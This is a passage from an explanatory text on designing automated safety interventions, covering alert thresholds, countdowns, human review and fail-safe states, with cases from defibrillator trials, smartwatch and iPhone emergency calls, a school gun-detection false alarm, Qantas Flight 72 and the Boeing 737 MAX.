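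The method seems to have worked. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), ACAS X has a lower risk of near collisions than TCAS and gives fewer alerts. It improves on TCAS even when two aircraft are flying level and 500 feet apart vertically, where an alert is usually unnecessary. RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Both kinds of error could fall because the older rules had not made the best use of the available information. Once a system does, waiting longer to reduce alerts will again make it somewhat less safe.

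### A randomised trial of waiting

Implanted defibrillators provide unusually good evidence about waiting, because researchers have randomly assigned patients to different settings. The devices can deliver shocks or antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid pulses that the patient may hardly notice. Doctors used to program them to act quickly and at fairly low heart rates, because they thought any delay could be fatal.

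The MADIT-RIT trial tested that belief on 1,500 patients at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial's three groups, and *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Ursaru, Costache and colleagues, 2022) lists the delays in full.

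| Group | When the device acted |
|---|---|
| Conventional | At 170 beats a minute or more |
| High-rate | At 200 beats a minute or more |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more |

The high-rate group had a higher threshold, and the delayed group had a longer wait. The wait was shorter for faster rhythms because they leave less time to act.

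*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) reports that patients with the high-rate setting received inappropriate therapy at about a fifth of the rate in the conventional group (hazard ratio 0.21). They also died at less than half the rate (hazard ratio 0.45).

Appropriate treatments also became less common, without any increase in harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. The conventional devices had often identified the rhythm correctly but treated it when they could have left it alone. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* concludes more generally that stopping a dangerous rhythm does not prove the patient would have died of it. A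 company that counted every correct detection as a life saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit of its device.

### Why fewer patients may have died

Ruwald and colleagues found that the risk of death was 2.6 times as high in patients who had received inappropriate therapy, and 6.3 times as high in those who had received appropriate shocks. Needless shocks may harm the heart, but sicker hearts also produce more fast rhythms, so the shocks may be a sign of illness instead of a cause of death.

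Fleeman and Aleong describe a study of 1,411 patients that supports this second reading. Needless shocks that followed atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, were associated with a higher risk of death, but those caused by a broken wire were not, although the heart was shocked in both cases.

Illness cannot easily explain the difference between the groups in MADIT-RIT, however, because random assignment should have spread the sickest patients evenly. The settings may have caused the difference, or it may have been partly chance. The American College of Cardiology raised the possibility that pacing does harm. Ruwald and colleagues found no extra risk in patients who had received only appropriate pacing, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out. After accounting for the recorded treatments, they found that conventional settings still doubled the risk of death compared with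 high-rate settings, so those treatments may not fully explain the difference.

Chance could plausibly explain that doubling, since only 71 patients died during an average follow-up of 1.4 years, and the range of uncertainty runs from almost no difference to nearly four times the risk. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating". The evidence for the large fall in needless therapy is much stronger, and that fall would justify the new settings even if they had no effect on survival.

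### Later trials and current practice

Other studies also support waiting longer. In PREPARE, an earlier study, longer detection times and less aggressive settings cut the share of patients who received shocks in the first year from 17% to 9%, without more fainting caused by abnormal rhythms. ADVANCE III, a later randomised trial, compared devices that acted after 18 fast beats out of 24 with devices that waited for 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks and did not increase fainting.

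Better detection also helps. Fleeman and Aleong report that only 1.9% of patients a year received an inappropriate shock in the PainFree SST study, which combined careful settings with software that recognises harmless rhythms. In major trials from the early 2000s, 13% to 17% of patients received one.

The survival benefit has been harder to reproduce. In *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues (2022) reprogrammed the defibrillators of 193 patients and compared them with 254 earlier patients at the same centre. Inappropriate therapy fell from 2.4% to zero, but death rates were similar (3.5% before and 4.1% after). The study was small and did not assign patients at random, so it is weak evidence against a benefit.

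An international consensus statement in 2015, updated in 2019, recommended setting implantable defibrillators to treat at higher heart rates or after longer detection times. According to *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, a study of Japanese registries, typical advice since the MADIT-RIT trial is to set the device to use pacing and shocks above a threshold of 200 to 250 beats a minute. Between 170 and that threshold, the advice is for the device either to wait 60 seconds before treating or only to record the rhythm.

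Doctors were slow to apply this to patients who already had a device. Martini and colleagues cite a study of defibrillators implanted before the trial came out. Within 20 months of the trial's publication, doctors had reprogrammed 64% of these devices, but only 2% had the high-rate or delayed settings. Martini and colleagues suggest that doctors may not have wanted to change the settings until a patient had received a needless shock.

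Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, whom Stuart quotes in *AHA*, recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that waiting would make devices systematically miss some important rhythms, but thought that patients would be better off overall.

### Harms without a clear last moment

A system can wait until the last safe moment only if there is one. Suppose each day of delay adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal event. Because one more day always adds so little risk, a system that decides each morning whether to wait until tomorrow may keep waiting, even though the total risk reaches nearly 4% after 40 days.

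Cardiologists also have to decide how long to wait before implanting a defibrillator. European guidelines advise against implanting one in the first 40 days after a heart attack, but the risk of sudden death is highest in the first 30. Ursaru and colleagues argue that the 40-day limit is arbitrary, because it partly reflects which patients the early trials left out. Of the 77 patients with weak hearts in their study, 7 needed a defibrillator before the 40 days were over, and 67 of the other 70 still qualified for one at the end.

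These figures are weak evidence against waiting, because the researchers selected patients from among people who later received a defibrillator, so most of them were bound to qualify. Two randomised trials of early implantation provide stronger evidence. In both, the devices reduced sudden deaths, but deaths from other causes offset the gain. Waiting may therefore be right on average, even though some patients die during the wait.

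When a harm builds up gradually, the designer should set a date for the decision in advance, based on evidence about when the risk is greatest. Otherwise the system can keep delaying the decision.

### Interventions that become violent when late

A late intervention often has to be more forceful. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) with an obstacle 40 metres ahead can stop in time by slowing at 5 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. If it starts braking one second later, it has only 20 metres left and must slow at 10 metres per second squared, which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road. A driver close behind may not be able to brake that hard. A needless intervention therefore does more harm the later it comes, and a designer who treats that harm as fixed will make the system wait too long.

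An F-16's automatic system can wait longer before acting because the aircraft can recover with a 5g pull, which its pilot trains for and wears equipment to help withstand. The same manoeuvre in an airliner could injure passengers who aren't wearing seat belts. Not every aircraft can therefore rely on such a strong recovery, even though waiting longer would reduce nuisance activations.

*The Defibrillation Conundrum* explains that shocks from a defibrillator can also injure heart muscle, which is a reason to avoid unnecessary shocks. But ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous rhythm, generally stops the heart from pumping blood, so a long wait would be fatal. This is why even the delayed group in MADIT-RIT received treatment after 2.5 seconds when the heart rate was 250 beats per minute or more.

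A gentle early action can sometimes make it safe to postpone the decision. If the car in the example slows at only 2 metres per second squared during the first second, it must then slow at 7.7 to stop in time, instead of 10. Some defibrillators try pacing while they charge for a shock. If the pacing works, the patient doesn't need the shock, and if it fails, the device has lost little or no time.

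## Choosing how far to intervene and who can cancel it

An automated system has several options between doing nothing and taking full control, such as braking gently while the radar takes another reading. A graded response orders these steps so that the system can start with a message and go further only if the evidence gets stronger or time runs short. The designer has to decide how much evidence each step needs and who can stop the system before the next one.

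### A threshold for each step

Suppose a car is travelling at motorway speed and a camera picks up signs that the driver may be losing consciousness. The table lists six things the car could do. The values for benefits and harms are invented, and they are measured in units of the annoyance caused by one needless dashboard message.

| Step | Benefit if the driver is losing consciousness | Cost if the driver is fine | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous step above |
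|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform: show a message suggesting a break | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Warn: sound a loud alarm | 300 | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| Ask for confirmation: tell the driver to touch the wheel | 400 | 10 | 2% | 5% |
| Count down: stop in 10 seconds unless the driver responds | 800 | 60 | 7% | 11% |
| Act partly: slow down now, but let the driver speed up again | 900 | 160 | 15% | 50% |
| Override fully: stop now, whatever the driver does | 950 | 460 | 33% | 86% |

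The fourth column uses the formula C / (C + B) to compare each step with doing nothing. The last column applies the same formula to what each step adds to the one before it. The countdown, for example, adds 400 to B and 50 to C, so it becomes a better choice than the previous step at 50 / 450, or about 11%.

A designer who looked only at the fourth column would stop the car far too often. At a probability of 40%, stopping immediately is worth 104 on average (40% of 950, minus 60% of 460), which is better than doing nothing, but the countdown is worth 284.

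The table leaves out the information in the driver's reply. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the driver is losing consciousness, so the car tells the driver to touch the wheel. If 5% of alert drivers fail to respond in time, compared with 80% of those losing consciousness, then silence multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. That is enough to start slowing down, but not for a full override. Asking is therefore more useful than its row in the table suggests, if there is time for an answer.

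### The trial of a nearly hard stop

When a doctor orders a risky combination of drugs, hospital software can ask for confirmation or block the order. A soft stop usually requires only that the doctor acknowledge the alert, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that prevents the action altogether, or allows it only if a third party overrides the block.

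Hard stops, which block an order, are appealing because clinicians tend to ignore most pop-up alerts. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a hard stop at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. The trial concerned orders for warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept prescribing them.

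Strom and his colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the new alert or to the usual phone call. The alert blocked the order and said that prescribing both drugs was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The researchers called it "nearly" hard because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

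The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and in 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert. Clinicians therefore reordered the drug about half as often with the hard stop (43% versus 86.5%). The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

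The trial ended early because of delays in treating four patients in the hard-stop group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, should have received it as a precaution but never did. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the alert. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians.

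Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers had not checked how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. Orders for 52 patients set off the hard stop. If a delay were as bad as a serious bleed, the alert would have had to prevent more than four serious bleeds among those patients to be worthwhile. The delays did no detectable harm, so preventing fewer bleeds would probably have been enough. The trial compared the hard stop with a phone call, not a soft stop, so hospitals cannot learn from it how much of the benefit a gentler alert would have achieved.

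It does show that a hard stop is dangerous when the rule behind it has legitimate exceptions. Some patients needed the drug that the software blocked. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using hard stops "extremely judiciously" and gives the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. It is hard to think of a good reason for that order. When a rule has exceptions, a soft stop that asks for a reason seems the better default. A hospital that still wants a hard stop should have someone follow up each blocked order, because the software cannot make sure that the patient gets a suitable alternative.

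### A watch that calls for help

Unlike a soft stop, a countdown lets the system go ahead unless the person objects. This makes sense when the emergency would prevent the person from answering. Google's Pixel Watch 3, for example, can call emergency services if the wearer's heart seems to have stopped.

In *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, Shah and Sunshine (2025) explain that the watch first has to register a sudden drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has gone, and extra lights and sensors check for a weak pulse. If all three tests agree, the watch vibrates and shows a message. After about 15 seconds, according to Google, it plays a loud sound and starts a countdown. It places the call only after the wearer has been unresponsive for a total of 35 seconds. The wearer can cancel the process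 by tapping a button or by moving the arm purposefully, which someone without a pulse could not do.

In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a watch could detect when its wearer's pulse stops. Cardiac arrests are too rare to wait for, so the researchers simulated them by cutting off the blood supply to volunteers' wrists with a tourniquet. They had first confirmed that the signal looked similar in patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped to test their implanted defibrillators. The watch detected 67% of the simulated arrests. In everyday use, it made one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 user-years.

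A single call is too few to establish the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one call every four years to one in several centuries. If the published rate is right, watches worn by a million people would make about 46,000 needless calls a year. If 300 of those people had an unwitnessed cardiac arrest that year (a rough assumption), the watches would detect about 200, so about one call in 230 would be for a real arrest.

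That may still be worthwhile. Shah and Sunshine cite survival rates around Seattle of 20% for witnessed arrests and 4% for unwitnessed ones. If the watch closed that gap, it would save about 32 people in the example, with roughly 1,400 needless calls for each life saved. This is optimistic, because a watch cannot start chest compressions as a bystander can. But a needless call does little harm if the wearer answers the dispatcher and explains, though it does far more if an ambulance has to go and look.

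### How long the countdown should last

A longer countdown lets more people cancel but delays help for those who need it. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, measured how quickly people respond. They gave volunteers watches that sounded or vibrated at unpredictable times between noon and 10 p.m., and analysed the responses of 25 of them. Half of all alarms were cancelled in under three seconds, and the researchers' model gave these results:

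| Alarm | Cancelled within 10 seconds | Cancelled within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 89.4% | 95.5% |
| Vibration, with or without sound | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Some experimental detectors produce more than 500 false alarms per user per year. Hup and colleagues calculate that a 20-second countdown would reduce that number to about two, which they suspect is still too many. They estimate that each extra 10 seconds of delay lowers the chance of survival by about 1%, and recommend that Google shorten its 35-second wait to between 10 and 20 seconds.

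That recommendation depends on people responding as quickly as they did in the study. The volunteers knew that alarms were coming, and the fastest earned extra money. None of them was asleep or older than 64. Google's own figures, which Hup and colleagues also cite, are less favourable. Of 31 false alarms, wearers cancelled 90% within 15 seconds and 97% within 35. Calling after 15 seconds would have led to about three needless calls instead of one. In the example of a million wearers, the shorter wait would save less than one extra life a year and add about 90,000 needless calls. These 31 alarms are weak evidence for choosing 35 seconds, but they are a good reason not to shorten the wait based on a daytime experiment.

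### When silence means nothing

Silence is good evidence of incapacity only if people who are well nearly always answer. In the study by Hup and colleagues, 0.4% of vibrating alarms were still going after 20 seconds. If people who have collapsed never answer, silence is about 250 times as common among them as among people who are well. But if 9 out of 10 people who are well don't notice the alarm, silence is only 1.1 times as common among those who have collapsed, which makes it almost useless as evidence.

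Skiers with iPhones are close to the second case. When Apple's crash detection detects a jolt like that of a severe car crash, the phone sounds an alarm and calls emergency services after a 20-second countdown. A fall in the snow can produce a similar jolt, and the phone is often deep in a pocket under thick clothes. During one weekend in December 2022, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated calls from four ski areas, none involving an emergency, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). The recorded message correctly told dispatchers that the owner was "not responding to their phone", but wrongly reported a severe car crash.

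Eastman, in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, reports that the calls rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January. Dispatchers phoned each skier back and, if nobody answered, ski patrollers went to the location. Summit County's dispatch director said that this diverted resources from people who needed them and that the volume of calls was "desensitizing" her staff. But in AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers*, a dispatch supervisor in Utah asks skiers to leave the feature on, because someone could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. The Utah centre was receiving three to five alerts a day, while Summit County had as many as 20, which may explain some of the disagreement.

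Calls from roads are more often real. Salaz reports in *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* that a volunteer fire department elsewhere in Colorado has about five false alarms for each real emergency. Typically, a driver leaves a phone on the roof of the car, the phone falls onto the road, and the driver is then too far away to hear the countdown. In Tache, a rural municipality in Manitoba, 4 of the 12 alerts so far in 2026 were genuine, according to Head Topics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge*. One was for a fiery collision between two lorries, and the crew was already on its way when the first human caller rang.

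Designers can respond to this without changing the crash detector. When a phone detects that it is on a ski slope, it could require a harder jolt or sound the alarm for longer. It could also check whether its owner gets up and skis on, which is much better evidence of the owner's condition than an unanswered alarm.

Emergency services can also adjust their response. Tache's fire chief no longer sends a full team to an iPhone alert. *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service* reports that 147 participants aged 75 and over set off 1,897 alarms, only 22 of which were real emergencies. The alarms went to a social service, which could often resolve them by contacting the person or someone close to them. Sending an ambulance each time would have meant more than 80 trips for each real emergency.

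### Cars that stop and cars that push back

Driver-incapacity systems combine a countdown with increasingly forceful prompts. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist is an early example. If the driver stops steering and using the pedals, the car gives visual and audible warnings. If the driver still doesn't respond, it jolts the brakes. Finally, it turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop while steering to stay in its lane. The driver can take back control at any point before that.

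The jolt is useful even if it wakes nobody. It is much harder to miss than a chime, so a driver who doesn't react to it is much more likely to be unconscious. It also does little harm if the driver is well. Stopping is the more dangerous step, because a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it, even when the driver really has collapsed. Some later systems therefore try to move the car towards the edge of the road first. This reduces the harm from a mistaken stop, so by the formula it should also lower the threshold for stopping.

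European speed assistance deliberately intervenes less. Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have a system that detects the speed limit, usually with a camera and a digital map, and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Carmakers can use a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot, or an automatic reduction in power. Drivers can override the last two by pressing the accelerator harder. They can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

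Leaving the final decision to the driver makes sense here. The system can misread a sign on a side road or miss a temporary limit, and a sudden loss of power while overtaking could be dangerous. Most speeding also ends without a crash, so preventing any one instance has little benefit. However, the system can do little about people who speed on purpose, who may well cause a large part of the harm. It mainly helps drivers who have not noticed the limit, so it resembles the soft paternalist's treatment of the man on the bridge.

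### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

When the person affected cannot judge whether there is an emergency, a designer can have somebody else check before the system acts. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, does this with Omnilert, software that looks for guns in images from more than 7,000 school cameras. On 20 October 2025 the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun. Sixteen-year-old Taki Allen had been eating the crisps outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice.

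Two sets of people looked at the image. Omnilert's own staff thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it with a short video, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The school district's reviewers then rejected it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

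- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a member of the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

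Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon.

The review took two minutes and reached the right answer, but cancelling the alert did not stop someone from sending the same picture to the police by another route. The district had also sent the alert to the principal "for awareness purposes". Maryland's education inspector general found that the principal had not noticed the cancellation and had received no training on Omnilert, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*. The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year and sending alerts to fewer people.

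The four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. No court has ruled on the claims. The remedy depends on which of the two accounts is right. The district needs a clearer notice if she missed the cancellation, or a rule about who has the final say if she knew about it and went ahead.

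Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review, because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". The inspector general found that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Alerts that are so often false can be acceptable grounds for a step that takes an official two minutes, but they would be indefensible grounds for sending armed police. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that, according to the complaint, this alert carried a 90% confidence rating. Given how many alerts were false, that rating probably did not mean a 90% chance of a gun, and anyone who read it that way would have been badly misled.

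The district also has reason to worry about missed guns. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same product failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The district therefore cannot simply raise Omnilert's threshold to eliminate false alerts, although no threshold would detect a gun that the cameras cannot see.

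### What a reviewer needs

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that adding a person to an automated process is unlikely, by itself, to prevent harmful outcomes. It defines a human operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. It also lists false assumptions about operators, including that they know what to do and have a suitable way to intervene.

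The first requirement for human review is time. The Kenwood reviewers needed about two minutes. A school can probably wait that long in most cases, but people could be hurt or killed in that time if there were a gunman. A watch that has detected a cardiac arrest cannot wait two minutes, since the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% a minute without resuscitation. When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, there is no time for review. For hazards this fast, people can only decide beforehand, when they set the threshold and the countdown.

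Reviewers also need information that the detector did not use. Someone who sees only the frame that triggered the false alert may make the same mistake, as Omnilert's staff did. A video of a boy eating crisps would settle the question. The reviewers' decision also has to reach whoever acts next. If the officers had known that three reviewers had already rejected the alert, they might have arrived with their guns holstered.

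Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but a better rule would make an exception for new evidence. For example, a principal who looks out of a window and sees a gun should call the police even if the alert was cancelled. The software could support this rule by marking the alert's picture as rejected wherever it appears, so that nobody could pass it on without the warning.

A reviewer without these things may serve mainly as someone to blame. The *TechDispatch* cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. After the Kenwood incident, both Omnilert and the school superintendent said the system had worked as intended. That was true of the software, but what happened to the students also depended on an untrained principal and a notice that was easy to miss.

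A veto can be temporary. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions that expire by themselves. For example, a driver might pause an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past, after which the car resumes. Nobody has to remember to switch the system back. Summit County's dispatch director hoped skiers would turn off crash detection at the resort, but a skier who forgot to turn it back on would be without it on an icy drive home. Turning it off only until the phone left the slopes would avoid both the false alarms and the unprotected drive.

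### When the person cancelling is impaired

A countdown gives a cancel button to someone who may not be fit to use it, which matters more in some emergencies than in others. A deliberate turn of the wrist is excellent evidence that a person's heart is beating, so Google's watch can safely accept it as a cancellation. After a car crash, the same movement is poor evidence that the person is unhurt, because a driver with a head injury may tap "I'm OK" and lose consciousness ten minutes later.

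Some people also have a reason to cancel, because the call may bring police. In Prince Edward Island, Canada, crash alerts have helped police find impaired drivers, according to P.E.I. RCMP's *Crash detection technology alert first responders in PEI* (2025). Most of the roughly 90 alerts in a year were not real collisions, but police charged five people in incidents involving crash detection. A drunk driver who crashes but can still reach the phone will probably cancel the call, even if a passenger is hurt.

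A system could require a response that an impaired person would find difficult before it cancels an intervention. A sleepy driver can touch the wheel out of habit and doze off again, so a car could require a few seconds of normal steering, or discount the driver's first two replies if it has to prompt them a third time within ten minutes. This also makes it harder for a healthy person to stop a needless intervention. Someone who is merely tired, old or unused to the device may fail a test meant to catch people who are drunk or concussed.

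Cancelling can instead move the system to a milder response. If the owner cancels after a severe jolt, a phone might drop the emergency call but message a friend the owner chose in advance, much as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature relies on a person the user has named. The friend can ring and notice slurred speech, which a cancel button cannot detect. If the owner is fine, the mistake leads only to a short conversation.

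The case for removing the cancel button is stronger when other people are in danger. An ignition interlock would be pointless if a drunk driver could dismiss it. But a sober driver who gets a false reading cannot dismiss it either. The threshold therefore has to be higher than for a system with a cancel button, or somebody else has to be available to release the car quickly.

When only the user is at risk, the user can decide beforehand how far the system should intervene and who can cancel it, like a gambler who has his betting account locked until morning. A man with diabetes who knows that low blood sugar makes him confused and stubborn could set his watch so that, during an episode, only his wife can cancel its call for help.

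## Planning for the system's own failures

Even a well-chosen threshold can do harm if the sensor it relies on breaks, so the designer has to decide in advance what the system should do when part of it fails. In a fail-safe design, a failure moves the system to a safe state, in which it does little or no harm. For example, a lift's brakes need power to stay open, so they grip if the power fails, which leaves the passengers stuck but keeps the lift from falling.

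### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is a good safe state for a lift because a stationary lift endangers nobody. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in its lane can cause a crash, as NHTSA warned in the case of drunk drivers.

Switching off is safe only if someone or something else can take over. If the radar behind a car's automatic braking fails, the system can turn itself off and light a warning lamp, because the driver can still brake. Until the radar is repaired, though, the car won't brake automatically in an emergency. A robotaxi with no driver cannot safely switch off at 30 mph. It needs enough working equipment to steer and brake until it reaches a safe place, so its designers have to give it backups. Engineers call a system that can keep operating after a failure fail-operational.

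The same system can need both approaches at different moments. A ground-collision avoidance system that fails in level flight can switch off and leave the flying to the pilot. If it fails halfway through a recovery and the pilot is unconscious, switching off would be fatal.

Sometimes the right safe state depends on whether the probability of an emergency exceeds a threshold. Suppose the sensor in a drunk-driving lockout fails while the car is parked. The system can then judge the risk only from the base rate, about one impaired trip in 1,800. If preventing a drunk trip is worth about $1,300, locking the car makes sense only if a wrong lockout costs less than about 70 cents, so the system should let the car start. But a driver might unplug the sensor before a night out, in which case the failure would be evidence of drinking and locking the car could be right.

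### A procedure for choosing safe states

A designer can work through the problem in three steps:

1. **List the failures.** Include dead sensors, lost power, lost communications and software errors. Also include readings that are wrong but look valid, because the system will act on them.
2. **Name a safe state for each phase of use.** A lockout that fails in a parked car and one that fails on a motorway need separate answers.
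3. **Check how the system gets there.** The route must not depend on the part that has failed, and it must not create a new danger on the way.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had a scheme of this kind. An engineering report it filed with a California regulator lists five "degraded states" (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something minor that needs maintenance | Finishes its shift |
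| 2 | Part of a safety system, though the car can still drive | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Something that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually on its backup system while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

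The scheme is sensible because the car attempts less as it loses abilities, but it covers only malfunctions the car can detect. In the accidents described below, the equipment either passed on bad data as valid or worked as designed and still got the situation wrong.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers responded to an emergency that did not exist. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to one of three units that supply flight data. The unit began sending brief, wildly wrong values, called spikes, and labelling them as valid.

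Some of the spikes were in the readings for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, and lowering the nose corrects it. Two minutes after the fault began, the flight computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

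The computers had a defence against bad data. Normally they averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed greatly from those of the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike, but not against spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Because the other two units worked correctly throughout the flight, a rule that always took the middle of the three readings would have ignored the bad unit, although it would fail if two units went wrong together.

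The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once. According to the ATSB, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it fell about 150 feet. None of the earlier messages had suggested a problem with the flight controls. The crew also could not silence false warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. They diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

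Airbus redesigned how its computers process the angle of attack, and the maker of the data unit made the unit better at detecting its own errors. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this design flaw had made an aircraft dive. That rate was within the certification limit for a failure of this severity. Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had all missed the flaw.

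### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a more basic weakness. Its engines are larger than the previous model's and sit higher and further forward, which makes the control column feel too light when the aircraft approaches a stall. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down at a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

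MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. In its review of the accidents, the FAA (2020) describes what happened when that sensor gave a constant false reading:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
2. The pilot used a switch on the control wheel to move it back.
3. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

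The pilot's resistance was good evidence that the aircraft was not about to stall, but the software used it only as a signal to start again. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so after several commands, pulling on the column was no longer enough to raise the nose.

A repair had left a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 miscalibrated. The plane crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

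Pilots could stop MCAS with two cut-out switches between the seats. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done so and landed at their destination, and the FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could cope. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure. But a crew first had to work out what was wrong, and the alert that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing had also followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

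Investigators still disagree about the second crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names only MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The US National Transportation Safety Board replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, which also reports that regulators had required written instructions for pilots but no formal training.

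Both positions could be right. A well-prepared crew might have saved the aircraft, but a design that needs a quick and correct diagnosis from every crew will eventually meet one that cannot provide it. The FAA now requires that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing made these changes:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
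- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilot's switch no longer resets it.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone.
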